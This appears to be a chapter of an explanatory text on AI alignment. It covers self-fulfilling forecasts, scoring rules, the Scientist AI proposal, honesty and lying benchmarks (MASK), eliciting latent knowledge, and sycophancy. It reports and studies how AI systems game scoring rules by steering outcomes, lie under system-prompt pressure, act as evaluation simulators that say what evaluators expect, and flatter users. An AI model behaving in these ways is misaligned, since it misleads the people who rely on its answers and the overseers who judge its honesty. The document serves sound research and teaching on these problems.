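The accurate forecast has the worst score. An AI that maximized its score would forecast 0 or 1, because either forecast makes the outcome so much easier to predict that it outweighs an error of 20 percentage points. The two forecasts score equally, so the AI could choose either, although one leaves the bank fairly safe and the other makes a run four times as likely.

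In this example, the accurate forecast would score best if the slope were below 0.5 instead of 0.6. But that depends on the self-consistent forecast being exactly 0.5. If q = 0.24 + 0.2p, the self-consistent forecast is 0.3, and the best score comes from forecasting about 0.23, when the true probability is about 0.29. For any straight-line influence, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

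p − q = slope × (p − 0.5).

Whenever the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, it is too extreme, and the error grows with the forecaster's influence and the forecast's distance from 0.5.

### How far a better scoring rule can help

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, there are cases in which the only self-consistent forecast is not the best-scoring one, even when the world dampens the forecast's influence. If the influence is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. In simulations with five possible outcomes and the equivalent of the Brier score, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the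 true probabilities was 0.10.

When there are only two possible outcomes, a principal who knows an upper limit on the forecaster's influence can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired. But this makes the stakes very uneven. Under the rules that Oesterheld and colleagues construct, the penalty for a small misreport grows exponentially with the probability, so it might be millions of dollars near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. They prove that every rule with the same guarantee has a similar defect. An AI trained on such a rule might predict badly wherever the stakes were low.

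With three or more outcomes, even this is impossible. Under any proper scoring rule, some error remains possible, and for small amounts of influence it grows at least in proportion to that influence. Most practical forecasts have more than two outcomes, so better scoring rules alone look like a poor defence.

Accuracy may not determine which forecast to publish, either. In Oesterheld and colleagues' own version of the bank example, readers react in a more complicated way, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, so a perfectly accurate forecaster could publish any of them. The Brier score ranks 10% and 90% equally, and both above 60%, because it rewards predictability regardless of what happens to the bank.

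### Taking the effect out of the score

Other remedies change what the forecaster optimizes. In one, the forecaster treats the outcome probabilities as fixed while choosing a forecast, then observes the new probabilities and repeats. In the simple bank example, the forecasts start at 0.9 and move to 0.74, 0.64 and 0.59, approaching 0.5. The forecaster never chooses a forecast for its effect. When there are several self-consistent forecasts, though, the result depends on the starting point. In the more complicated example, a forecaster that starts just below 60% ends at 10%, while one that starts just above 60% ends at 90%.

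A counterfactual oracle, as Everitt and colleagues describe it, is rewarded for how accurate its answer would be if nobody read it. An operator could approximate this by sealing a random share of the answers and scoring only those. This removes the oracle's incentive to steer the outcome, but its answer then predicts what would happen if nobody read it. If the chance of a run is 30% when nobody sees a forecast, the oracle will answer 30%, and publishing that answer in the simple example would raise the chance to 38%.

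A forecaster can also make a separate forecast for each way people might respond, which helps even when no single forecast would be accurate. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) imagine that officials impose social distancing if a forecast gives more than a 50% chance of many Covid-19 cases, and that distancing always prevents them. A forecast above 50% then prevents the cases it predicts, and any other forecast lets them happen. But a forecaster who predicts many cases without distancing and few with it will be right whatever the officials do.

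Conditional forecasts can create a new incentive to misreport, because the forecaster may influence which option people choose. Suppose a treatment succeeds 50% of the time and an alternative 25% of the time, and a doctor picks whichever has the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead the doctor to pick the first treatment, and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the first treatment a 20% chance, the doctor picks the second, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. The false forecast goes undetected because the first treatment is never tried.

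*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes this incentive by having at least two forecasters compete. Each receives its own score minus the average of the others' scores. Steering the doctor to the more predictable treatment raises all their scores equally, so no forecaster gains from it. The doctor believes the most favourable forecast for each treatment. A forecaster that understates the benefits of the better treatment therefore can't stop an honest rival from getting it chosen, and one that overstates the benefits of the worse treatment loses points when the doctor tries it. Hudson proves that, in equilibrium, the decision-maker gets the option they most prefer. In a toy environment with eight actions, models trained this way became more accurate about all the actions, while ordinary training made models better at predicting the chosen action and worse at predicting the rest. The proof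 assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which real forecasters don't.

Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring only the squared error and ignoring the variance. By that standard, the accurate bank forecast wins, with a loss of 0 against 0.04 for the extremes. The principal doesn't know the true probability but can estimate the squared error without bias from n outcomes that follow the same forecast f, using

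(r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1),

where r is the share of those outcomes in which the event happened. This needs at least two outcomes per forecast. A traffic forecaster can easily collect them, but an election happens once. Chan suggests a flat fee combined with audits, which suits human experts but, as Chan concedes, is hard to apply to an algorithm.

### Feedback loops in predictive policing

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts, even when no process is aimed at changing it. Some police departments use crime forecasts to decide where to patrol, and patrols discover crimes that would otherwise go unrecorded. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but the records happen to list 60 crimes in district A and 40 in district B. Each day, the police patrol the district with more recorded crimes and record one new crime there. After 100 days, the records list 160 crimes in A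 and 40 in B, so A's share has risen from 60% to 80%. After 900 days, A's share is 96%.

Danielle Ensign and colleagues analysed this kind of loop in 2018 and found that police could keep returning to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rates. The forecasts do harm if residents of district A face ever more stops and arrests. But the training procedure only fits the records it has. Training on the same 100 records would give the same forecast even if patrols drove recorded crime down instead of up. Because training doesn't select the model for its effect on policing, the loop is a case of bad measurement, like the proxy labels that made a cost predictor understate Black patients' needs.

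An ordinary purchasing decision can favor models that influence what they predict. Suppose a police department tries two programs for a year each, asking both where the next recorded crime will be. The first gives each of two districts 50%, the department splits its patrols evenly, and the program has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. The second gives district A 100%, so the department sends every patrol there, records crimes only there, and finds that the program has a loss of 0. If the department buys the second program for its better record, it has selected a model for its effect on the outcome, although nobody at the department or the vendor wanted a self-fulfilling forecast. Both programs output the same kind of number throughout, and the selection comes from using deployment results to choose between them. This supports the view that the right alignment concept depends on a system's role.

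Hudson lists four ways a predictor might come to steer outcomes even if developers never directly train it to. It might search through possible predictions for one with a high expected score. Developers or markets might select among predictors, as in the purchasing example. A model trained only on historical data might generalize to maximizing its score when it can influence the outcome. Or developers might build powerful models by some process other than today's gradual adjustment of a network's weights. The first and third require the model to have learned something like an aim, while the second can produce steering even when the predictor is a lookup table.

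### The Scientist AI proposal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building powerful AI systems that predict and explain without pursuing goals. They call such a system a Scientist AI and want to use it for research and as a check on AI agents. They suggest that it could avoid self-fulfilling forecasts by answering as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world, much like a counterfactual oracle.

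*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea formally. Its proposed system is built around a predictor that estimates how probable a statement is given some context. The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed prior and dataset. Training must be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that the objective, the updates and the choice among saved versions must not depend on what happens when people use the predictor's answers. Keeping whichever version had the lowest error after deployment would break this requirement, as would the police department's trial.

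The predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. In the bank example, it could estimate the chance of a run if the newspaper published a forecast of 30%, 50% or 90%. Separate software called the scaffold would then look for a forecast that remained accurate after publication. If there were several, the scaffold would choose among them by explicit criteria that people can inspect, such as the lowest predicted harm, which would favour a 10% forecast over a 90% one. A guardrail in the scaffold also withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. According to Lu and Bengio (2026) in *AI Safety*, this predictor differs from current leading models in that it can forecast how an action would change the world, but causing the change does not improve its training score.

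The formal definition of consequence-invariance requires training to treat two futures alike if the prior doesn't distinguish between them. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at each step, with odds that depend partly on the predictor's forecast. A predictor that respects the symmetry between up and down can't steer the number towards +5 from every starting point, because it would have to exert an equal pull towards −5. It could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The definition therefore excludes many kinds of steering but not all, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that compliance is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

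### What the safety bound assumes

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, raises the odds of a specified harm beyond a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. They group predictors by their loss, which measures disagreement with the posterior, and prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

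R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would require it to approve 100 bad messages to each. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The case for a small C is that training on fixed data gives no signal about which predictors are dangerous, so it should not favour them.

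Bengio and colleagues call the 1% figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the example is so reassuring because it does, and neural networks often violate that assumption. A predictor that had never learned to recognize slow emotional manipulation could approve all 10,000 messages for that one reason, just as a classifier that looks for rulers makes the same error on every benign lesion with a ruler beside it. Whether such a flaw is rare among predictors with similar loss is an empirical question. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it might not be rare if dangerous errors had little effect on the loss. They also note that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice, and that experiments could show that R is too large but could not certify that it is small.

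A fallback result requires neither C nor R. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the system is then safe if the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place. Bengio and colleagues have to assume that the posterior is safe in this way, because many answers that each pass the guardrail could together cause serious harm.

They leave a good deal out of scope:

- Honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
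- Deliberate misuse, and inputs designed to fool the system
- Data or priors that someone has engineered to produce harmful predictions
- Several such predictors interacting
- Agents built on top of the predictor

The paper also doesn't claim to have fully solved the problem of getting a model to reveal everything it has learned. It specifies what the system must do but doesn't supply a finished algorithm for preparing its data, so the case for the system is so far theoretical.

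### Retraining on data the predictor has influenced

A predictor's answers may affect the world, and records of the results may later enter its training data. Bengio and colleagues argue that no training run rewards a predictor for having caused those results, because each run uses a fixed dataset and later observations can enter only a new dataset for a new run.

This answers the worry about steering within a run. It does not by itself prevent feedback loops, because the policing model also fits a fixed set of records each time. The proposal's treatment of data may help. If the data include the fact that officers on patrol reported a crime in district A, the predictor can take the patrols into account when it estimates how much crime there is, but only if the data also show where police had not looked.

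Selection outside training is harder to rule out. Developers can follow the rules in every training run and still abandon a line of predictors that sold badly, or copy the design of one whose forecasts kept coming true. Hudson names economic competition as one such selection pressure. Consequence-invariance would have to cover these decisions too, which no training algorithm can ensure.

### Learning from people who have goals

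Much human writing shows people trying to persuade, flatter or deceive someone. A base language model isn't rewarded for readers' reactions, but it may learn to imitate writers who cared about them. Keeping the effects of a model's outputs out of its training would not prevent this.

The proposed remedy is to change what the predictor learns from the text. Software first converts each source into a true statement about what the source said. In Lu and Bengio's example, a company claims its product is safe. The dataset records that the company made this claim on a certain date, and the predictor has to estimate separately, from all the evidence, whether the product is safe. The predictor can then use the company's motives to explain the claim without adopting them.

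This makes imitation less likely to be mistaken for an answer, but it relies on the predictor distinguishing the two kinds of statement where almost all the evidence is what people have said. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because one fact can explain many people's claims more simply than a separate explanation for each. That seems plausible for whether a drug works, which experiments can also test, but it is less clear for a disputed account of a private conversation or a falsehood that most sources repeat. Bengio and colleagues treat their expectation as a premise that needs testing, for instance by checking whether the predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrased and contradictory statements.

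### Agents built on the predictor

Anyone with an accurate predictor can turn it into an agent with a short program that lists the possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve some goal, and carries out the one most likely to succeed. If the possible actions were a biopsy, a referral and a second photograph, the program would be a version of the lesion agent, even though the predictor inside it had no aims.

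Bengio and colleagues accept this and regard it as an advantage. The goal would be written in code that people can read and audit instead of being encoded in a network's weights, and the predictor could check each action for likely harm. Lu and Bengio describe an agent that proposes a software patch. Before the agent installs it, the predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and explicit thresholds determine whether it is installed.

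The arrangement protects against a predictor that skews its estimates to bring about particular outcomes, but not against a bad goal in the surrounding program. An agent that searches through thousands of plans will also tend to find those whose harm the predictor underestimates, just as best-of-n selection finds a reward model's errors. If developers improve the agent by training the predictor on how well the agent's plans turn out, they reintroduce the signal the design was meant to exclude. Bengio and colleagues warn that their analysis does not cover such training.

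## Honesty and the gap between belief and statement

Bengio and colleagues call their predictor honest, although it has no goals and isn't trying to inform anyone. In everyday use, honesty requires both a belief and a statement that matches it. A lesion classifier returns only a score, and it isn't obvious what belief that score would contradict if the classifier were dishonest.

### Four properties that come apart

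Researchers who study honesty often use "accuracy" for true beliefs and "truthfulness" for true statements. A system is honest if its statements match its beliefs, and calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If we assume for now that the lesion chat model has beliefs, it can have any one of these properties without another.

| Present | Absent | Case |
|---|---|---|
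| Accuracy | Truthfulness | The model correctly believes that a lesion is malignant but tells the patient it is benign. |
| Honesty | Accuracy | The model wrongly believes that a lesion is benign, and says so. |
| Truthfulness | Honesty | The model wrongly believes that a malignant lesion is benign, but calls it malignant to sell a biopsy. |
| Calibration | Accuracy | Of the lesions that the model gives a 47% chance of being malignant, 47% are, so its best guess ("benign") is wrong about nearly half of them. |
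| Truthfulness | Calibration | Every diagnosis the model states is correct, but it always adds that it is only 60% sure. |
| Calibration | Honesty | The model believes that some lesions have a 47% chance of being malignant and the rest 2%, but tells every patient 10%. |

The beliefs in the last row are the border classifier's scores. Giving every patient the archive's overall rate of 10% is perfectly calibrated, but here it hides nearly all the information in those scores.

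An honest statement can be false because the speaker lacks information or has a bad model of the world. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both cases with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats a call that happens to be wrong, though nobody in that position could have done better. Another has perfect linesmen but wrongly suspects them of taking bribes, and so disallows a good goal. Similarly, a lesion classifier can go wrong because of a blurred photograph or poor training.

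### One output in two roles

Suppose someone wants to check whether the lesion classifier is honest. Its statement about a photograph is the score it gives, 0.47. The obvious way to find out what it believes is to run it on the photograph again, which produces 0.47 again. The statement and the belief match because they are the same output, and they would match whatever the score was. On this argument, we learn nothing about a classifier by calling it honest.

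Evans and colleagues note that their own definition can be satisfied in a similarly trivial way, since a system with no beliefs that makes no statements counts as perfectly honest. A chat model is different because people can ask it about the same lesion in different circumstances and compare the answers.

Lying usually requires more than a mismatch between belief and statement. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) follows a standard philosophical definition, on which a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to accept as true. Evans and colleagues define an AI lie without mentioning belief, as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth.

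The definitions classify some cases differently. The model that sells a biopsy with an accidentally true diagnosis is lying by the first definition but not by the second. A headline generator tuned only for clicks may produce lies by the second definition even if it has no beliefs. Evans and colleagues focus on systems that use language, but their definition could also cover a false risk score from a model that a clinic tuned to sell biopsies.

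### How MASK detects a lie

MASK, the test that Ren and colleagues built, is the clearest use so far of the gap between belief and statement. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a claim with a known answer, such as whether the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The test has three steps:

1. **Pressure.** The model receives a prompt, written by a person, that gives it a reason to assert something false, for example in a press statement. Its reply is the statement S.
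2. **Belief.** In separate conversations, the researchers ask about the claim three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no claims, they also ask two related questions. If the answers agree, they count as the belief B. If not, the model has no belief about the claim.
3. **Comparison.** Another language model converts the replies into definite values, such as "above 5%", and a program compares them. If S differs from B, the model has lied.

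The honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples on which the model lies, so evasive replies and missing beliefs count the same as honest answers. A model that lies in 40% of cases, states its belief in 35% and evades in 25% scores 60%.

Ren and colleagues left out prompts that offer new evidence, because these might change what the model believes, and they ignored lies of omission. They wrote prompts in which a false reply could plausibly mislead somebody, but did not test for intent. When they labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, outside the role it had been playing, whether its earlier replies were true. Its answers matched the test's verdicts in 83.6% of cases.

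### What MASK found

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Of the ten whose exact rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (26.6% of cases) and Grok 2 most often (63.0%). None of the leading models they compared stated its belief in more than 46% of cases.

Across 27 of the models, the amount of computation used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Models trained with more computation therefore tended to be more accurate but not more honest.

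Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring. Ren and colleagues found that larger models give consistent answers more often, so they are counted as having more beliefs that they could contradict. Suppose a small model has beliefs about 50% of the claims and a large one about 90%, and each contradicts its beliefs half the time. The small model then lies about 25% of the claims and the large one about 45%, although they are equally willing to lie. In an online post, also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers report that other versions of the score give slightly weaker but still negative correlations. They are confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but they are not confident that it declines.

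Some newer models do much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, gives scores of 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, all from 2026. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* tested seven more models. Most were no more honest than the original trend would predict, but two were far more honest and also among the most accurate. How developers train a model therefore seems to matter more than its size.

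The improvement hasn't been steady, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a lower honesty rate than for the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. The newer model was more willing to make false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked, when told to by a system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a chatbot. In its written reasoning, the model recognized that the claim was false but complied because the request seemed low in harm.

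Such cases are hard to judge because MASK doesn't check intent. If the business wants its customers to believe the claim, both the business and the model have some part in the lie. If everyone involved knows that the chatbot is playing a conspiracy theorist, there may be no lie.

### Are consistent answers beliefs?

All these results depend on treating a model's neutral answers as its beliefs. A critic could object that the model just answers different kinds of prompts differently, and that there is no reason to count the neutral answer as its belief rather than the other. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the debate about whether models believe things as people do, and define belief by consistency instead.

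Friedl and colleagues mention two philosophical accounts of belief that bear on the objection. On a dispositional account, having a belief means behaving in certain ways, so consistent answers are part of having one. But answers given under pressure are behaviour too, and anyone who holds this account has to explain why they count for less. On a representational account, a belief is an internal state that represents something as true, and consistent answers are only indirect evidence of it.

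The reasoning of Mythos 5.1 is better evidence than consistency alone, because the model identified the claim as false while producing the false reply. An experiment on smaller models supports the same conclusion. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) compared models' internal activity on prompts designed to elicit honest and dishonest behaviour. They turned the difference into an adjustment for each layer and applied these adjustments while the models took the MASK test. By their measure, honesty rose from 20.8% to 38.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and improved in all seven models they tested. The adjustments were the same for every question, so they could not have supplied the answers, and the information must already have been available in the model or the prompt.

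Neither result shows that language models have beliefs in the full human sense, but both make it harder to dismiss the neutral answer as one reply among many. Classifiers can also meet the consistency standard. The lesion classifier does so if it gives a photograph the same score after someone rotates or crops it, but it has no second setting in which it gives a different answer about the same lesion.

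### Looking for a gap in a classifier

Researchers can look for a gap between a network's belief and its statement by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the larger network's internal activity. Last-layer retraining has shown that a network can contain the right features and still return the wrong label. For example, a probe might detect signs of cancer in a lesion classifier's internal activity even though the classifier labels the lesion "benign".

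This is better described as a mistake than as knowing one thing and saying another. Evans and colleagues expect a good method to attribute only beliefs that predict what a system does when it acts competently, and that correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour. A feature that the last layer ignores meets neither condition. The classifier isn't being dishonest, but the clinic would be if it knew the probe was more reliable and still gave patients the classifier's label as its best estimate.

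The verdict is less clear if the classifier uses the feature in some settings but not in others. Suppose it also receives the payer's name, and scores the same lesion at 0.47 when the patient is paying but 0.05 when an insurer is. Who pays is not evidence about the lesion, so we could treat the first score as the belief and the second as a statement that contradicts it, much as MASK does. A developer could produce such a classifier by training it on falsified labels for insured patients. The classifier would then have the mismatch between belief and statement that lying requires, but the intent to deceive would be the developer's.

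A gap between belief and statement can also arise after the classifier has produced its score. If the classifier returns 0.47 and the hospital's software prints 0.10 to avoid paying for a biopsy, the hospital is being dishonest. Evans and colleagues describe a spokesperson who sincerely repeats what other staff at the company know to be false. The company has lied, even if the spokesperson hasn't. Changing a score isn't always dishonest, though. If an audit shows that the classifier is overconfident and that scores of 0.60 should be 0.47, correcting the scores makes the hospital's letters more truthful. The hospital's belief is the relevant one because the hospital is making the statement.

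Instead of altering scores, the hospital could retrain the classifier on falsified labels until it returned 0.10 by itself. No check of the classifier's honesty would then find a mismatch. Evans and colleagues warn that developers, or the training process itself, could get round a rule against dishonesty this way, by making a system believe the falsehood it is supposed to state. This is one of their main reasons for proposing standards of truthfulness instead. An auditor can compare the printed score with patients' outcomes without knowing what the classifier believes.

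Third, an explanation may misstate the reasons for a decision. Suppose the clinic's report attributes a high score to an irregular border, but the classifier was responding to a ruler. If a separate program wrote the explanation, the classifier made no claim about its reasons, so it can't have lied about them. The clinic is dishonest if it knew about the ruler, careless if it never checked, and mistaken if it checked properly and missed the problem.

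A chat model that both diagnoses and explains is a better candidate for dishonesty, because the diagnosis and the explanation come from one system. Researchers can crop out the ruler and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it does, the explanation was false, but it may still have been sincere, since a model may have no information about what caused its output. Showing dishonesty would require evidence that the model represented the ruler as its reason and named the border anyway.

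### Eliciting latent knowledge

Someone has to label the examples used to train a probe, and people can label only what they are able to judge. This limits the use of probes to find out what a system knows without trusting what it says. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem of training a system to report what it knows, including about things that its developers can't check. They called it eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

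Friedl and colleagues call a fact latent for people who don't observe it directly. A system may know more about it because it has better access, or because it makes better use of the same data. In one of their examples, a drone and its operator receive the same laser measurements, but only the drone's AI can work out the shapes of nearby objects from them.

The main example is an AI that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. The developers can check an answer about temperature against the measurements. They also want to know whether the sun was shining, but nobody recorded that, so they can at most reward answers that match their own best guess.

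An AI that always earns this reward might have learned to be honest. In the paper's definition, an answer y is honest if no other answer ŷ is more probable in the AI's own model of the world:

Pr(y | what the AI observes) ≥ Pr(ŷ | what the AI observes).

The AI might instead have learned to give the answer the evaluator would consider most likely. Friedl and colleagues call such a system an evaluation simulator.

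To see how the two can differ, suppose the evaluators look only at temperature and rainfall and judge warm, dry days to be sunny. They are always right in the region that supplies the training data. In another region, strong winds on a few such days raise enough dust to hide the sun. The AI can recognize these days because it also sees the wind speed.

| Day | Truth | Honest answer | Simulator's answer |
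|---|---|---|---|
| Training: warm, dry, calm | Sunny | Sunny | Sunny |
| Training: cold, wet | Not sunny | Not sunny | Not sunny |
| New region: warm, dry, very windy | Not sunny | Not sunny | Sunny |

### Why perfect feedback isn't enough

The central theorem of Friedl and colleagues turns this example into a general result. The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody recorded the sunshine, so the reward depends on the evaluator's best guess.
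2. During training, that guess is always right. The honest reporter and the simulator therefore give the same answers and earn the same reward.
3. A training method that is indifferent between equally capable systems has no basis for choosing the honest one.
4. It may therefore produce the simulator, which will call the dusty day sunny even though its own model of the world makes sunshine improbable.

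No training method that depends only on a system's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even with perfect feedback. The same problem arose in the ruler archive, where every label was correct but no photograph distinguished the two rules.

The theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, not that it will or how often. In real training, networks learn some rules more readily than others, which might favour honesty or work against it. A second theorem is more worrying in practice. If the system can learn to predict the mistakes evaluators make during training, every sufficiently capable system will be a simulator. For example, if the training data included dusty days that evaluators called sunny, an honest answer would lose reward. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because a system can't learn to predict them.

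Friedl and colleagues also prove that when a system is capable enough and has enough information to identify the right answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Developers can then reward honesty by rewarding true answers, provided they can check which answers are true. Using a proper scoring rule doesn't avoid this requirement, because calculating the score also requires the true outcome. ELK also requires the system to stay honest after training, when its answers no longer earn reward.

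The theorem covers only training on behaviour, so it doesn't apply to methods that look inside the system, but these methods still leave the ambiguity. Suppose researchers train a probe on photographs that pathologists have labelled correctly. The probe could learn to detect cancer or to detect what a pathologist would call cancer, since the two agree on every training example. Researchers would need some other reason to prefer one interpretation, such as evidence about how the network uses the feature.

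Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI, but they do not develop the claim. One of their examples is in effect a classifier, which labels code as correct or incorrect and learns from a human engineer's verdicts. Even if all those verdicts are right, it may learn to predict what the engineer would say, and so approve code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

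The same ambiguity applies to this classifier, but the charge of dishonesty does not. The classifier can predict the engineer's verdict by detecting only the faults the engineer would notice. If it missed the subtle fault, its label is wrong but doesn't hide anything it detected. Friedl and colleagues can assume that their system has learned the truth even when its output is false, because they consider a system that chooses the best policy under every change to its environment. An earlier theorem shows that such a system must have learned how its environment works. Good performance on one task doesn't show that a frozen classifier has learned this.

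### Honesty without a separate belief

Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". An answer is non-strategic if nothing has selected it for its consequences, though it can still be mistaken.

A classifier can meet or fail this standard even if it has no belief apart from its score. The lesion classifier is non-strategic when it learns from an old archive, but becomes strategic if the clinic keeps whichever version sells the most biopsies. "Honest" therefore has a useful meaning for classifiers, but it describes how developers select the scores, not whether the scores match a belief.

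A calibrated and non-strategic system could still give every patient the same estimate of 10%, if its designers had built it to. The Scientist AI is trained to give the posterior for each question, which rules this out and brings the standard closer to the one in ELK, where an honest answer is the system's best guess.

None of these requirements includes an intention to deceive, which is essential to lying as Ren and colleagues define it. The weather simulator is dishonest by Friedl and colleagues' definition because it outputs "sunny" when its own model gives sunshine a low probability. But if it does so only because training reinforced such answers, and not to make anyone believe that the sun is out, it isn't lying by Ren and colleagues' definition.

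Even a non-strategic predictor can reproduce its evaluators' errors. If it learns from pathologists' diagnoses as though they were facts, it will report what a pathologist would say, regardless of the consequences. The Scientist AI's data would record each diagnosis only as somebody's claim. But nobody can directly check the predictor's answers about lesions that pathologists misjudge, so it may still have learned to report what a pathologist would say.

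## Sycophancy in models that answer and models that grade

A predictor that reports what a pathologist would say gives everyone the same answer, while a sycophantic system's answer changes with the listener. If a patient writes "I'm sure this mole is harmless" and the lesion chat model becomes more reassuring, it may be giving the answer the patient hoped for. It may also be using information in the message, since people sometimes know that a mole has looked the same for twenty years.

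### A cue, a shift and a worse answer

Many tests of sycophancy count how often a model agrees with a false statement, or drops a right answer when the user objects. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, argue that such counts miss subtler cases. They call a response sycophantic only if it meets three conditions:

1. **A cue.** The user expresses or implies a belief, a preference or a view of themselves.
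2. **A shift.** The response moves towards the cue, for instance by agreeing, building on the user's assumption or leaving out a correction.
3. **A worse answer.** The shift costs the response some accuracy, independence, a needed caveat or another part of what they call epistemic integrity.

In one of their examples, a user complains that an advisor is overreacting and says the introduction to a paper is clear enough for a top conference. One reply praises the introduction but suggests checking whether it anticipates reviewers' concerns. Another says that the advisor is probably too cautious and that more revision would waste time. Only the second meets all three conditions, though a test for factual errors might pass both.

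Three annotators applied the conditions to 48 items. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.67 on the final verdict and 0.72 on the third condition, but only 0.46 on whether there was a cue. The pilot is small, but agreement about cues may have been lower because almost any message implies some preference.

### How far an answer should move

The third condition requires a standard for how much an answer should change. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) takes its standard from Bayes' rule and treats a user's opinion as evidence.

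Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model is 80% sure of A. A user who is right about such questions 60% of the time says B. The model's odds on A were 0.8/0.2 = 4. The user would say B with probability 0.4 if A were right and 0.6 if B were right, so the new odds are

4 × 0.4/0.6 ≈ 2.67,

or a probability of about 73%. A model that stays at 80% ignores evidence, and one that falls to 40% is sycophantic. A fall to 40% would be reasonable only if the user were right six times out of seven.

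Nobody knows how reliable most users are, so Atwell and colleagues compare a model's probability for the same outcome across three prompts. The first includes no opinion, the second includes a named third person's belief that the outcome will occur, and the third presents that belief as the user's own, with "I believe". If the two people's opinions are equally good evidence, any shift beyond the one caused by the third person's opinion is sycophantic. The table gives the shifts in log odds. A shift of 1.16 raises a probability of 50% to 76%, and a shift of 0.07 raises it to 52%.

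| Model | Shift for a third person's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

GPT-4o mini changed its answers mostly because someone had stated an opinion, and only a little because that person was the user. A test without a third person's opinion for comparison would have counted the whole change as sycophancy. The method assumes that the user's opinion and the third person's are equally informative. That is reasonable for one of the study's tasks, predicting how strangers' negotiations will end, but less so when patients comment on their own moles.

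Atwell and colleagues also measured how far each answer was from the one Bayes' rule implies, given the model's own stated probabilities. Adding the user's opinion raised GPT-4o mini's typical error by about 0.10 when the model had reacted too strongly to the other evidence, and lowered it by about 0.10 when the model had reacted too weakly. They describe the second case as being right for the wrong reason. The two effects can cancel out in an average, so a model may look no worse even though its answers depend on who is speaking.

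### Classifiers that see an opinion

A lesion classifier that receives only a photograph can't be sycophantic, because it can't shift towards a view that isn't in its input. Suppose the clinic adds the referral note, in which the family doctor has written "probably melanoma". The photograph alone gives a 20% chance of malignancy, and the doctor is right 60% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the score should rise to 27%. If the score rises to 60% instead and goes back to that doctor, the classifier meets all three conditions for sycophancy.

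The most likely cause is ordinary distribution shift. If the doctors in the archive were right six times out of seven, 60% was the correct score there, and the classifier has applied the same rule to a less reliable doctor. It has no information about who will read the score. Whether its error should be called sycophancy depends on where the clinic sends the score. A dermatologist would receive a poor estimate, while the family doctor would receive what looks like independent confirmation of a guess, even though that guess largely produced the score. Such false confirmation is the usual harm of sycophancy.

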